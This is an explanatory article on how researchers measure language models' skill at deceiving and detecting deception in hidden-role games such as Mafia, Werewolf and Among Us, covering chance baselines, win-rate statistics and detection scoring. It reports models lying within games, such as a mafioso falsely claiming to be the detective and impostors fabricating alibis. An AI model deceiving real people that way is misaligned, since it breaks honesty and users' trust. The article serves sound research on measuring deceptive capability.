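# Measuring deception and detection skill in hidden-role game experiments

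## Hidden-role games and the skills they are used to measure

Hidden-role games, also called social deduction games, are group games in which every player secretly belongs to one of two sides and one side wins by staying unidentified. Mafia, Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us are well-known examples. The smaller side (mafia, werewolves, impostors) deceives the others and usually knows who its members are. The majority (town, villagers, crewmates) does not know who the deceivers are and must identify them from what players say and do before it loses too many of its own members.

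Researchers now have large language models play these games to measure how well a model deceives and how well it detects deception in others. The games suit this purpose because the software assigns the roles, so the experimenter knows who was hiding what. The rules also give the deceiving side a reason to mislead, so nobody has to instruct a model to lie. But the games reward many things besides deceiving and detecting, and a model can win through any of them.

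### The rules

Mafia and Werewolf are essentially the same game, in which play alternates between night and day. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) has models play by typical rules. At night, one mafioso chooses a player to kill, and a detective, who belongs to the town, chooses a player to investigate and privately learns that player's role. During the day, the survivors talk in rounds, with one public message each, and then vote. The player with the most votes is eliminated, and ties are broken at random. The town wins if every mafioso is eliminated, and the mafia wins if everyone else is.

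Games with more players add more special roles. The nine-player Werewolf game in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) has three werewolves, three plain villagers, a seer (Werewolf's detective), a witch who can save or poison, and a hunter who, under certain conditions, may shoot someone when dying. In this version, the werewolves win at parity, as soon as they equal the other side in number.

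*AMONGAGENTS* (Chi, Mao and Tang, 2024) turned the video game Among Us into a text game, and later experiments build on that version. The players are the crew of a spaceship with 14 rooms. Crewmates complete tasks around the ship. Impostors pretend to do tasks, kill crewmates, and take shortcuts that only they can use (vents, in most versions). Players generally see only what happens in the room they are in. When somebody reports a body or presses the emergency button, the living players meet, discuss for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing every task or ejecting every impostor. Impostors win by killing enough crewmates, and in Chi and colleagues' version they also win if time runs out.

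Talking is only part of Among Us, since a side can win or lose on movement alone. The software also logs where everyone was, so an experimenter can check a claim such as "I was in Admin" against the record, which is not possible in Mafia.

### How a language model plays

A model receives all its information about the game as text. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the software assembles a prompt from the rules, the public history and the player's private information. The model writes a reply, and the software parses it into a legal action, such as a vote, an accusation or a night kill.

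Costa and Vicente's prompt is about 800 words long and contains the rules, the player's name and a growing log. The log is labeled as the player's memory and begins with the player's secret role. During discussion, the model returns one message, which the program cuts off at 200 characters. During the vote, it returns a name. If a reply breaks the required format, the program announces that the player stayed silent or, during the vote, casts a random vote for the player. A model that often breaks the format will therefore lose games for reasons unrelated to deception.

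In Among Us, the model chooses its move from a list. The paper *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) includes a sample turn in which an impostor is in the Electrical room, two steps into the game. The prompt gives the map, the identities of both impostors, recent sightings and five possible moves. The model replies with a summary of events so far, a plan and an action. It takes the vent to Security because it has a fake task there that could serve as an alibi. Its notes from the previous turn still placed it in Medbay, which it had already left. The reply gave the correct location, but a player that repeated the outdated note at a meeting would say something false without planning to mislead anyone.

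### Lying, deceiving and the skills behind them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, but a statement can be a lie even if nobody believes it. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief, so an attempt that causes no false belief is not deception. A person can deceive without making a false statement, for example by making a true remark, wearing a wedding ring while unmarried, or staying silent.

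Golechha and Garriga-Alonso define lying as intentionally saying something factually incorrect, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead and gain an advantage. Their definition of deception includes failed attempts, whereas the traditional one covers only successes. A count of attempts measures how often a model tries to deceive, but not how well it does so. They also give hallucination, a model's confident invention of facts, as an example of lying without deception. This doesn't fit their definition of lying, which requires intent, so hallucinated falsehoods are better treated as a separate category.

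It is contested whether language models have beliefs and intentions, so a practical substitute is what the model's prompt says. If the prompt tells a player that it is the mafioso and the player then claims to be the detective, it is fair to call that a lie. Vaguer statements are harder to judge. Milkowski and Weninger (2026) point out in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* that training can reward hedged, agreeable wording, so a model may produce evasive text without intending to deceive.

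With that caution, three abilities need separate names:

- Deceptive skill is the ability to cause or keep false beliefs in others by what one says or does. It differs from how often one lies. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso likewise separate the capability to deceive from the propensity, or willingness, to do so.
- Detection skill is the ability to tell deceivers from honest players. A readiness to accuse is something else: a villager who accuses everybody will name the werewolf sooner or later.
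- General competence covers whatever helps in any role, such as following the rules, remembering events, planning and writing clearly.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* similarly distinguishes social reading (inferring hidden roles) from social influence (changing what the group does next). Influence is broader than deception, however, because an honest detective needs it as much as a mafioso does.

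Detection is complicated because players on both sides may lie. In Avalon, for example, Merlin is on the good side but has to stay anonymous or risk losing the game for that side. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) therefore treats spotting a deceptive message as separate from, and harder than, spotting a player's role.

Players can mislead others with true statements. Milkowski and Weninger give an example from Among Us: "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." A player who had just killed somebody in the next room could say this truthfully. They call this equivocation and distinguish it from falsification and concealment. An impostor who was in Electrical falsifies by saying "I was in Medbay the whole time." Concealment leaves out the incriminating part, as when a player says "I finished my tasks quickly" and omits a killing nearby. These categories can overlap.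 In versions where impostors have only fake tasks, an impostor who claims to have finished them is also stating a falsehood.

False statements made without intent to deceive are common enough to cause problems. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) describes players in earlier Among Us software that refer to rooms they never visited. Other players then treat the invented whereabouts as evidence and base accusations and votes on them.

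Players can also win without deceiving anyone. Mirakhor observes that an impostor can win by hiding until time runs out, and that a crewmate can eject the impostor with a lucky vote. Chi and colleagues tested an impostor that chose its actions at random. It won because the time limit passed in 55% of games against language-model crewmates that could not look back at their own earlier plans, and in 10% of games against crewmates that could. The impostor acted at random in both cases, so the difference came from the crewmates' planning.

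To credit an impostor with deceptive skill, an experimenter has to show that some crewmate came to believe, or went on believing, something false. It is not enough that the impostor hid and kept the crewmates ignorant. A crewmate facing six other players, two of them impostors, should start by assigning each a one-in-three chance of being an impostor. A crewmate who still assigns those chances when the game ends is ignorant rather than mistaken, and some philosophers deny that keeping a person ignorant counts as deceiving.

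### One game, read closely

Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia reduces the game to a single debate. Its four players are a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. During the night, the mafioso always kills a randomly chosen villager and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The three survivors then hold two rounds of discussion and vote without seeing each other's votes. If the mafioso and the detective vote against each other, the remaining villager decides the game.

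In one published game, GPT-5 Mini plays both Bob, the mafioso, and Diana, the detective, while Claude Sonnet 4 plays Alice, the villager. Bob opens by lamenting the death of Charlie and asking who last spoke with him. Diana immediately announces that her investigation identified Bob as the mafioso. Alice calls this a bold claim and asks why Diana picked Bob. Bob calls the claim "suspiciously convenient", asks why a detective would reveal so soon, and declares a vote for Diana. Diana repeats her finding. Alice, speaking last, calls Diana's certainty "compelling" and Bob's reaction "defensive", and says "I'm leaning toward believing Diana", but then votes to arrest Diana. The town arrests Diana by two votes to one, and the mafia wins.

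Bob is credited with the win, but it is weak evidence of deceptive skill, because a villager choosing at random between Bob and Diana would have given Bob the same win half the time. Bob never denies being the mafioso and never claims another role, so a strict count of lies would be close to zero. Bob only insinuates, and Alice's last message suggests that the insinuation failed. Alice may have been swayed by the doubt about Diana's timing after sending that message, or the vote may have been nearly arbitrary, or the reply may have broken the format and led the program to draw a name. The transcript does not show which of these happened.

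The loss shows nothing against Diana, who made the finding public at the first opportunity and then repeated it.

Alice probably failed, though some doubt was reasonable. The prompt contained the general rules of Mafia, so Alice could not know that the night was fixed, and a mafioso can always pose as the detective. But Bob offered no rival account, and Alice's own summary favoured Diana. Alice's vote did not match that stated judgement. The mismatch could reflect poor detection or simple inconsistency, which belongs under general competence.

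Costa and Vicente printed further games, chosen because they are amusing rather than typical, and two of them make useful comparisons. In one, DeepSeek V3.1 plays a mafioso who answers the detective's accusation by claiming to be the detective and to have investigated the third player and found a villager. The third player is a villager, says the correct result proves the claim, and votes out the real detective. The transcript therefore shows both the false belief and its cause. In the other game, the mafioso, played by Mistral 7B, is nearly passive and at one point remarks, "I have no reason to believe I am the mafia". The detective, played by the same model, never reveals the investigation and refers to itself in the third person. The villager finds this suspicious and votes the detective out. All three games have the same result line, but only the DeepSeek game is good evidence of deceptive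 skill.

### What a game leaves on record

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has two handy terms here: a deal is a starting assignment of roles and models, and an episode is one complete playthrough of a deal. One episode says little about any of its players. It does, however, leave several kinds of evidence:

- The result, which is a single win or loss for a whole side. Win rates mix several abilities for this reason, and so do the ratings that researchers build from results.
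- The votes, which show whom each player chose to remove. In the game with Alice, the vote contradicts the speech.
- Suspicion reports, meaning a player's stated or extracted probability that another player belongs to the deceiving side. Ordinary play doesn't produce these, so the experimenter has to interrupt and ask. With a report from Alice before and after the discussion, much of the guesswork above would be unnecessary.
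- Statements: the public messages and, in some set-ups, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.
- Movements, in Among Us: rooms visited, tasks done, kills, and who was present.

### Three experiments that recur

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games of text-based Among Us with 18 models that were popular in April 2025. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors, with models assigned to the seats at random. Each meeting had three rounds of discussion, and each game had a limit of 50 steps. The models received the rules but no sample strategies or personalities. The impostors' win condition is unclear. In the paper's text, they win when they outnumber the crewmates, but in the sample prompt equal numbers are enough, which is a difference of one kill when two impostors are alive.

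Mirakhor's AmongUs-X, part of a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 21 models and 8,718 games. In 1,920 games, one model controlled every player (self-play). In the other 6,798, one model played the crewmates and another played the impostors (cross-play). The games came in four sizes, with four or five crewmates and one or two impostors. Before and after each discussion, the software asks every living player how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. Mirakhor also gave the models a heavy scaffold of prompts, memory aids and checks to help them play, including ready-made alibis for impostors.

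Costa and Vicente ran 14,000 games of Mini-Mafia with ten models. Ten models can fill the game's three speaking roles in 1,000 ways. Costa and Vicente tested 140 of these combinations, with 100 games each, and in every combination a single model held at least two of the three roles.

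## Computing win rates by role against a chance baseline

A model's role win rate is the number of games it won in a given role divided by the number it played in that role. The roles need separate figures because the two sides rarely have equal chances. In AmongUs-X self-play, for example, crewmates won 74% of games. At those odds, two equally good models would have different overall win rates if chance made one a crewmate more often than the other. A model that was a crewmate in 80% of its games would win about 64% overall, while one that was a crewmate in 60% would win about 55%.

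The role can matter more than the model. Mirakhor had 37 pairs of models play each other in both roles. In 26 of those pairs, the crewmates came out ahead whichever model played them.

In self-play, a model's win rates in the two roles always add up to 100%, because copies of the model play both sides. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 87% of its self-play games as crewmate and therefore 13% as impostor. Either strong play as crewmate or weak play as impostor would produce this result.

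### How precise a win rate is

The standard error of a win rate p over n independent games is

SE = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

With 30 wins in 60 games, the standard error of the win rate is √(0.25 / 60) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so the true rate could plausibly be from 37% to 63%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

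Each closed-source model in AmongUs-X also played 60 self-play games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 52 of them as crewmate and GPT-5.4 Mini won 48, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 6.8 points here, so these games don't show a clear difference between the two models. GPT-5.4 won 38, and its gap of 23 points to Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance.

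Small samples are common in this field. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) had six models play an eight-player Werewolf game, with five self-play games per model. For five of the models, the villagers won two or three of the five games (40–60%), which Bailis and colleagues took as a sign that the game was balanced. But the standard error for five games is 22 percentage points. Pooling the five models gives 25 games and reduces the standard error to 10 points, which is enough to rule out a very lopsided game but doesn't make the estimate for any single model more precise.

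The standard error formula breaks down when a win rate is near 0% or 100%. A crewmate that wins 15 games out of 15 gets a standard error of zero, as if its rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range from 80% to 100%.

Second, the unit of observation is the game, because teammates share one result. If the same model holds both impostor seats, counting each seat's result separately makes the confidence interval too narrow. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used the bootstrap. They resampled their 2,054 games with replacement 1,000 times, recomputed the win rates for each sample, and took the interval from the spread of those rates. This handles shared results correctly as long as each draw takes a whole game.

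### The chance baseline for plain Mafia

The chance baseline is the win rate that random votes and actions would give under the same rules. For example, if two mafiosi play against five villagers and every day vote is random, the mafia wins 77% of games. A mafia that wins 70% of its games under those rules is below the baseline.

For Mafia without special roles, Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives a simple recursion, meaning a formula that works out each position from smaller ones. Let w(n, m) be the mafia's chance of winning when n players are alive, m of them are mafiosi, and a day vote is about to take place. A random vote removes a mafioso with probability m/n. The mafia then kills a villager during the night, so two players are gone by the next vote. This gives

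w(n, m) = (m/n) × w(n − 2, m − 1) + ((n − m)/n) × w(n − 2, m)

The chance is 0 once no mafioso is left. Under the common rule that equal numbers end the game, it is 1 as soon as there are at least as many mafiosi as villagers. The seven-player game then takes four steps:

- Three players, one mafioso: the vote misses with probability 2/3, and a miss loses the game. So w(3, 1) = 2/3.
- Five players, one mafioso: the first vote must miss as well. So w(5, 1) = 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15.
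- Five players, two mafiosi: a miss (3/5) loses the game, and a hit (2/5) leads to the three-player case. So w(5, 2) = 3/5 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 13/15.
- Seven players, two mafiosi: w(7, 2) = 5/7 × 13/15 + 2/7 × 8/15 = 81/105, or 0.77.

Random voting is a reasonable baseline even when players can talk, because in theory villagers without a detective can do no better. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) prove this in *Mafia*. The villagers can force a random vote by having everyone announce a number simultaneously, using the sum to select a player, and all voting for that player. The sum is random if at least one player chooses a number at random, and the mafia cannot block the vote while villagers hold the majority. No other strategy does better, because the mafiosi can behave exactly like villagers until they hold the majority.

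The proof assumes that mafiosi never give themselves away, which is what an experiment on deception is meant to test. If the mafia wins only 60% of a long series of seven-player games, below the 77% expected from random voting, the villagers found mafiosi more often than chance. The mafiosi must therefore have revealed something. A win rate above 77% is harder to interpret. The mafia may have misled the villagers, but two mafiosi who vote together can also decide a vote without deceiving anyone when the villagers scatter theirs.

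### Small rule changes move the baseline a lot

Under the equal-numbers rule, adding a sixth villager to the seven-player game raises the mafia's chance of winning from 0.77 to 27/32, or 0.84. The villagers still get three votes, but they vote with eight, six and four players alive instead of seven, five and three, so each vote is less likely to eliminate a mafioso.

The ending rule matters just as much. In Migdał's main version, play continues until one side is gone, so if one villager and one mafioso remain, they hold a last vote that amounts to a coin toss. In a six-player game with one mafioso, the mafioso wins with probability 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.625 if the game ends when the sides are equal, but only 0.3125 if the last vote takes place. In an eight-player game with two mafiosi, adding the last vote lowers the mafia's chance from 0.84 to 0.55. Games with an odd number of players are unaffected,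 because the two sides are never equal when a vote begins.

Many versions also let players skip a vote. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) shows that this removes the odd-even effect in games with one mafioso and no detective. With an even number of players, the villagers should skip the first vote. The night kill then leaves an odd number of players, so the extra villager doesn't reduce the villagers' chance of winning. In the six-player game under the equal-numbers rule, skipping lowers the mafioso's chance of winning from 0.625 to 0.533, the same as with five players.

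The baseline also depends on whether the game starts with a day or a night. If a seven-player game starts with a night, a villager dies before the first vote, and the mafia's baseline rises from 0.77 to w(6, 2) = 0.92.

Braverman and colleagues also show that in a large group of R players, the sides have comparable chances when the number of mafiosi is of the order of √R. In their simulations, an even contest needed about 0.64 × √R mafiosi, which would be two in a group of ten. The recursion gives a similar result, with two mafiosi among ten players having a 0.49 chance of winning when the last vote takes place. With one fewer villager, their chance rises to 0.70. The √R law describes how the balance scales in large games, so experiments with five to nine players need the recursion.

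The square root arises because the mafia acts day and night, while the villagers act only by day. Braverman and colleagues conjectured a more general rule for games in which the uninformed side acts in some other fraction of the rounds, and *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves their conjecture. In Among Us that fraction isn't fixed, since players vote only when someone calls a meeting, so no simple formula gives the baseline.

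#### Detectives and other special roles

A detective changes the odds far more than an extra villager does. Braverman and colleagues show that in large games with a single detective, the mafia needs a fixed share of all players to have a real chance, whereas without a detective it needs only on the order of √R members, where R is the number of players. The detective's most valuable knowledge is who the honest players are, because they can keep voting as a bloc after the detective dies.

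Brand works out the best possible play for games with one mafioso and one detective. In a five-player game that starts with a vote, the mafioso wins only 1 time in 6, compared with 8 in 15 when there is no detective. To win, the mafioso has to survive a first vote that spares the detective (3/4), kill the detective by chance that night (1/3), and survive a last vote among three players (2/3). However, the villagers need encrypted messages to learn whom to spare without exposing the detective to the mafia. Models chatting in the open normally can't send such messages, so 1/6 is a limit on what the mafioso's opponents could achieve and can't serve as a chance baseline.

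In Costa and Vicente's Mini-Mafia, the chance baseline depends on which players are assumed to vote at random. If all three survivors did, the mafioso would win two times in three. But the detective knows whom to vote for, so the better baseline assumes that only the villager votes at random, which gives the mafioso one win in two. A mafioso who wins 60% of these games is below the first baseline and above the second.

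When a game has many roles and rules, the chance baseline is easier to simulate than to derive. The experimenter keeps the game software, replaces the models' decisions with random legal ones, and runs 10,000 games, which keeps the standard error of the win rate at half a percentage point or less. Bailis and colleagues did something similar for their Werewolf game, which has two werewolves, a seer, a doctor and four ordinary villagers. When players exchanged no information, the villagers' side won 1.2% of 100,000 simulated games. When the seer always announced a discovered werewolf and everyone believed it, the villagers' side won every game.

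For the same number of players, with a night before the first vote, the recursion gives the villagers' side a 23% chance of winning, even without a doctor. The most likely reason for the gap is that Bailis and colleagues require a majority to exile anyone, and random votes seldom produce one. The models' results of 40–60% are therefore far above chance, but the villagers' side could win this often by sharing and believing the seer's findings, without any skill at spotting lies.

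A simulated baseline for Among Us needs more care, because crewmates who move at random do their tasks badly, which lets impostors win easily by timeout. Chi and colleagues' random impostor also won easily by timeout because the crewmates planned poorly. To isolate the effect of the meetings, an experimenter could keep the models' movements and randomise only their votes.

### Game size in AmongUs-X

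Mirakhor's self-play results show how strongly win rates depend on the set-up. The 21 models played a total of 480 games at each of four game sizes. The table gives the crewmates' win rate, with an interval from the formula above, and their detection skill. Detection skill measures how closely their stated suspicions match the true roles, with 1 being perfect. The last column gives the detection score a crewmate would get by assigning every other player a suspicion equal to the share of impostors among them.

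| Crewmates / impostors | Step limit | Crewmates the impostors must outlast | Crewmate win rate (95% interval) | Detection skill | Score for knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 1 | 20 | 3 | 0.935 (0.91–0.96) | 0.871 | 0.81 |
| 5 / 1 | 30 | 4 | 0.923 (0.90–0.95) | 0.883 | 0.84 |
| 4 / 2 | 30 | 2 | 0.456 (0.41–0.50) | 0.749 | 0.76 |
| 5 / 2 | 40 | 3 | 0.652 (0.61–0.69) | 0.776 | 0.78 |

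The overall 74% is the average of these four very different rates, so it depends on the mix of game sizes. With only the two-impostor games, it would be 55%. (Mirakhor also writes that impostors won 33% of self-play games, but the four rates give 26%.) Cross-play follows the same pattern, with crewmate win rates of 0.899, 0.867, 0.485 and 0.653.

The two six-player games are the cleanest to compare because they have the same step limit. Replacing one crewmate with a second impostor cuts the crewmates' win rate from 92% to 46%. Mirakhor attributes the drop to the two impostors covering for each other, citing the modest fall in detection skill, from about 0.87 to 0.75 across game sizes.

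There are simpler explanations, though. A lone impostor against five crewmates wins by numbers only after four of them are gone. An impostor has to wait three steps between kills, so killing all four takes at least nine steps. Two impostors against four crewmates need only two kills, which they can make almost at once, and the crewmates have to eject two players instead of one. Even in plain Mafia with random votes, where players don't cover for each other, having two mafiosi instead of one in a six-player game lowers the other side's chance of winning from 0.375 to 0.083.

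The fall in detection skill is also larger than it looks. In the game with four crewmates and two impostors, a crewmate who knows nothing should give each of the five other players a 40% chance of being an impostor, which would score 0.76. The models scored 0.749. In the one-impostor games they beat the equivalent score by about 0.05, so the crewmates' stated suspicions seem to have lost their whole advantage over guessing when a second impostor joined. The impostors may have covered for each other, or two impostors may be harder to identify than one, but we can't tell which from the win rates.

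### Step limits and game length

The four sizes also differ in length, from 20 to 40 steps. Length matters because the impostors win when time runs out, both in AmongUs-X and in Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's games. This rule rewards them for hiding.

If the rules gave crewmates the win instead, they could stay in groups, skip every vote and wait, so a high crewmate win rate would be weak evidence of detection skill.

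The impostors' win rate can depend heavily on how timeouts are counted. Suppose that in 100 games, crewmates eject all impostors in 35 and finish their tasks in 20, impostors outnumber the crewmates in 20, and time runs out in the other 25. The impostors' win rate is 45% if timeouts count as wins for them and 20% if they don't. Recounting old games under the other rule gives only a rough idea of the effect, since models told about that rule would have played differently. Measuring the effect properly requires running new games under that rule.

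A higher step limit also allows more kills and meetings and gives crewmates more time for their tasks. The models have more events to remember in a longer game, so general competence counts for more. With five crewmates and two impostors, an impostor win rate of 35% under the 40-step limit of AmongUs-X therefore isn't equivalent to 35% under Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's limit of 50.

### Splitting wins by how they came about

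The software records how each game ended, so researchers can break down a win rate by type of ending. Mirakhor distinguishes four endings: crewmates win by tasks or ejection, and impostors win by outnumbering or timeout.

Wins by ejection are the most relevant to detection, although they can also come from lucky votes. Task wins mostly reflect planning and movement. Timeouts may reflect good hiding, slow crewmates or a short time limit.

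Outnumbering is the most mixed category, because impostors may have killed all the missing crewmates, or the crewmates may have voted out some of their own. A wrongful ejection is at least a hint that someone held a false belief, whereas an impostor who kills three crewmates and never speaks gives no such hint. Wrongful ejections are therefore worth counting separately and comparing with the number that random votes would produce.

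Mirakhor breaks down all 74 cross-play match-ups in this way, counting each direction of a pair separately, and concludes that crewmates win almost entirely by identifying and voting out impostors. However, eight of the match-ups had only 20 games each, five at each size, and five games split among four endings are too few for a useful comparison.

Mini-Mafia avoids the problem by design, because the mafia can only win if the single vote removes the wrong player.

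### What to report

The most useful format is one line for each role and game size, giving the win rate with its interval, the number of games and the rule for timeouts. For AmongUs-X, a line could read: "Crewmates, four against two impostors, 30 steps, timeouts count for the impostors: 219 wins in 480 games, 46% (41–50%)." The counts for the four endings should appear beside it, along with a chance baseline simulated with the same software and a note on which decisions were random.

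If the experimenter needs a single overall figure, they should fix the weight of each role and game size in advance, so that a model doesn't gain from being assigned easier games more often. An uneven mix of roles and game sizes also skews any rating computed from these results, unless the rating formula accounts for it.

Choosing a group size with a baseline near 50% also helps. In plain Mafia that starts with a vote, the mafia's baseline is 53% with one mafioso among five players, which leaves room to detect both good and bad play. With two mafiosi among six players it is 92%, so even a perfect mafia could beat chance by only eight percentage points.

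## Scoring detection from votes and stated suspicions

Votes are the most direct record of detection in ordinary play because each vote, unlike a win, is one player's decision. Suspicion reports provide more detail. Neither measure means much unless it is compared with the score expected from guessing.

### Vote accuracy

Vote accuracy is the share of a majority-side player's votes that name a member of the deceiving side. The deceiving side's own votes don't count, because those players already know who the deceivers are.

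If n players are alive and m of them are deceivers, a random vote by a majority-side player is correct with probability m/(n − 1), since players don't vote for themselves. In a seven-player game with two impostors, that is 2/6, or 33%. Once the crewmates have ejected one impostor and lost one of their own, it is 1/4, and with three players left it is 1/2. A vote accuracy of 40% is better than chance at the first two stages and worse than chance at the last. The experimenter should therefore calculate this probability for each vote and add the probabilities to get the number of correct votes expected from guessing. For a player who cast ten votes at each of these stages, that number is 10.8 out of 30.

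Players can sometimes vote correctly without detecting deception. A detective votes on a private finding, and a crewmate who witnessed the kill names the killer. In AmongUs-X, Mirakhor's software also compares players' claims with its own log and marks contradictions as detected lies in the listeners' prompts. Votes based on such information should be counted separately.

Many games let players skip a vote, and how skips are scored can change the result. Counting a skip as a wrong vote penalises caution, which may be good play. Brand showed that villagers in some games should skip the first vote. Dropping skips from the count rewards a player who votes only when the answer is obvious. It is better to report both the share of votes skipped and the accuracy of the votes cast.

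Mirakhor's test of a staged debate format shows how much a detection score can depend on whether skipped meetings are counted. The skip rate was 37.3% with the format and 47.3% without it, and the rate of successful ejections was 40.2% with it and 33.3% without. If both rates are shares of all meetings, the crewmates ejected an impostor in 64% of the meetings they didn't skip with the format, and in 63% without it. The format would then have made them more willing to vote someone out but hardly more accurate. In the text, however, Mirakhor reports ejection accuracies of 76.2% with the format and 54.5% without it, which would be a large gain, but doesn't state what these are percentages of.

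Bauer (2025), in *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust*, tested five models on Secret Hitler, a game in which a liberal majority tries to identify a fascist minority that includes Hitler. After each round, Bauer privately asked the models to name every other player's role. "Unknown" was allowed but counted as wrong. A liberal in the five-player game faces two liberals, one fascist and Hitler, so random guesses in those proportions would be right with probability (1/2)² + (1/4)² + (1/4)² = 37.5%. The models scored between 14.4% and 44.3%, and only two beat this baseline. However, a model that often answers "unknown" can score below 37.5% without knowing less than a guesser. The baseline is also too easy to beat, because a liberal who calls every other player a liberal would score 50%, more than any of the five models, without identifying any fascists.

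Votes that copy other players are harder to account for. If players vote publicly and in turn, the last voter can copy the others and match their accuracy. Simultaneous voting, as in Mini-Mafia and AmongUs-X, prevents this but doesn't stop players from following what others have announced. In AmongUs-X, all players state how they intend to vote in the last round of discussion, so one crewmate who works out the answer can produce five correct votes. The experimenter can compare each vote with the suspicion the player reported before the discussion. It also helps to separately analyze votes cast when most players have settled on an innocent target, since a correct vote then can't come from copying the majority.

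A vote can also differ from what the player believes. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, object to scoring votes against true roles because players sometimes vote to mislead. This objection is weaker for ordinary villagers, who rarely gain by sparing a suspect, but it matters more in games with extra factions. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, a third faction that benefits from being suspected. A villager who sees that the Jester is deceiving people may still do best to vote for someone else.

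### Separating sensitivity from readiness to accuse

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgments, separates how well a person tells two things apart from how readily the person says yes. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of impostors whom a player accuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of crewmates whom the player accuses. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is

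d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A player who accuses impostors and crewmates equally often has a d′ of 0, however many accusations the player makes. Readiness to accuse has its own measure, the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative c means the player accuses readily, and a positive c means the player is reluctant to accuse. The table compares two crewmates who each judge two impostors and four other crewmates.

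| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors accused | 80% | 50% |
| Crewmates accused | 60% | 20% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | 0 + 0.84 = 0.84 |
| Criterion c | −0.55 | 0.42 |
| Accusations that are right | 40% | 56% |
| All judgments that are right | 53% | 70% |

Player A catches more impostors than Player B but is the worse detector, so counting caught impostors would rank the two incorrectly. The share of all judgments that are correct ranks B first, but a player who accuses nobody would score 67%, almost as much as B, because four of the six other players are innocent.

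A hit rate of 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite, so researchers commonly add half a case to each count and one to each total, which turns 4 hits out of 4 into 4.5 out of 5. d′ also requires a separate judgment about each player, which a single vote doesn't provide because voting for one suspect rules out voting for any other. For votes, accuracy relative to chance and the skip rate together serve a similar purpose.

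In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) collected separate judgments in 100 eight-player Werewolf games. Observers judged whether each public statement was deceptive, and the speaker's own label served as the correct answer. Spotting deceptive statements in this task was different from spotting werewolves, because villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive and werewolves labelled 76% of theirs.

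Agarwal and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 52% and a precision of 71–73%, meaning that about 72% of the statements observers flagged were deceptive. But about 72% of all judgments (1,228 of 1,711) concerned statements labelled deceptive, so an observer who flagged every statement would have scored about 72% on both measures.

The counts in their table give somewhat different rates from the ones printed beside them. Observers flagged 702 of 1,228 deceptive statements (57%) and 213 of 483 honest ones (44%), for a precision of 77% and an accuracy of 57%. The d′ is about 0.33, so the observers did a little better than guessing but worse than either player in the example above.

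### Asking players whom they suspect

A vote identifies only one suspect, while suspicion reports show how strongly a player suspects each of the others. In AmongUs-X, players report their suspicions before and after a discussion. The change between reports shows the discussion's effect, so it can also help measure deceivers' skill. Detection scores use only the majority side's reports.

Mirakhor collects the reports by two methods. In the verbal method, the model writes down the probability that each other player is an impostor. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because there may be two impostors. If the players know how many impostors there are, the probabilities should add up to that number, which gives a simple consistency check.

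The other method uses token probabilities. The software asks "Is j the Impostor?" about each player j and reads off how likely the model is to begin its answer with a form of "yes" or "no". The suspicion is

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.3 and the forms of "no" 0.5, the suspicion is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which Mirakhor had for 11 open-weight models but not for the closed ones. The question fits one-impostor games better, since "the Impostor" is ambiguous when there are two.

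A model's written probabilities and its token probabilities can differ considerably. Across 78,838 pairs of reports from the same moments in self-play, their correlation was only 0.34. The written probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, while the token probabilities fell more often in the middle. Mirakhor regards the token probabilities as closer to what the model internally believes, but they come from a forced one-word answer, which is a different task from weighing all the players together. An experimenter should choose one method in advance and not mix the two in a ranking.

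Suspicion reports can also come from models that read recorded games. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, recorded 200 seven-player Werewolf games and had 40 open-weight models read them from a villager-side player's point of view. All the models judged the same 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, so no model benefited from easier opponents or better teammates. Before each message, the model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). Models with up to 4 billion parameters rated true wolves 0.80 points higher than true villagers, and models with more than 10 billion rated them about 1.3 points higher.

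After a direct accusation, the models reported raising their suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98 points if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 if it was a wolf, so they discounted the wolves' accusations only slightly. When they already trusted the accuser, the accuser's true side made almost no difference: the shifts were 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for wolves.

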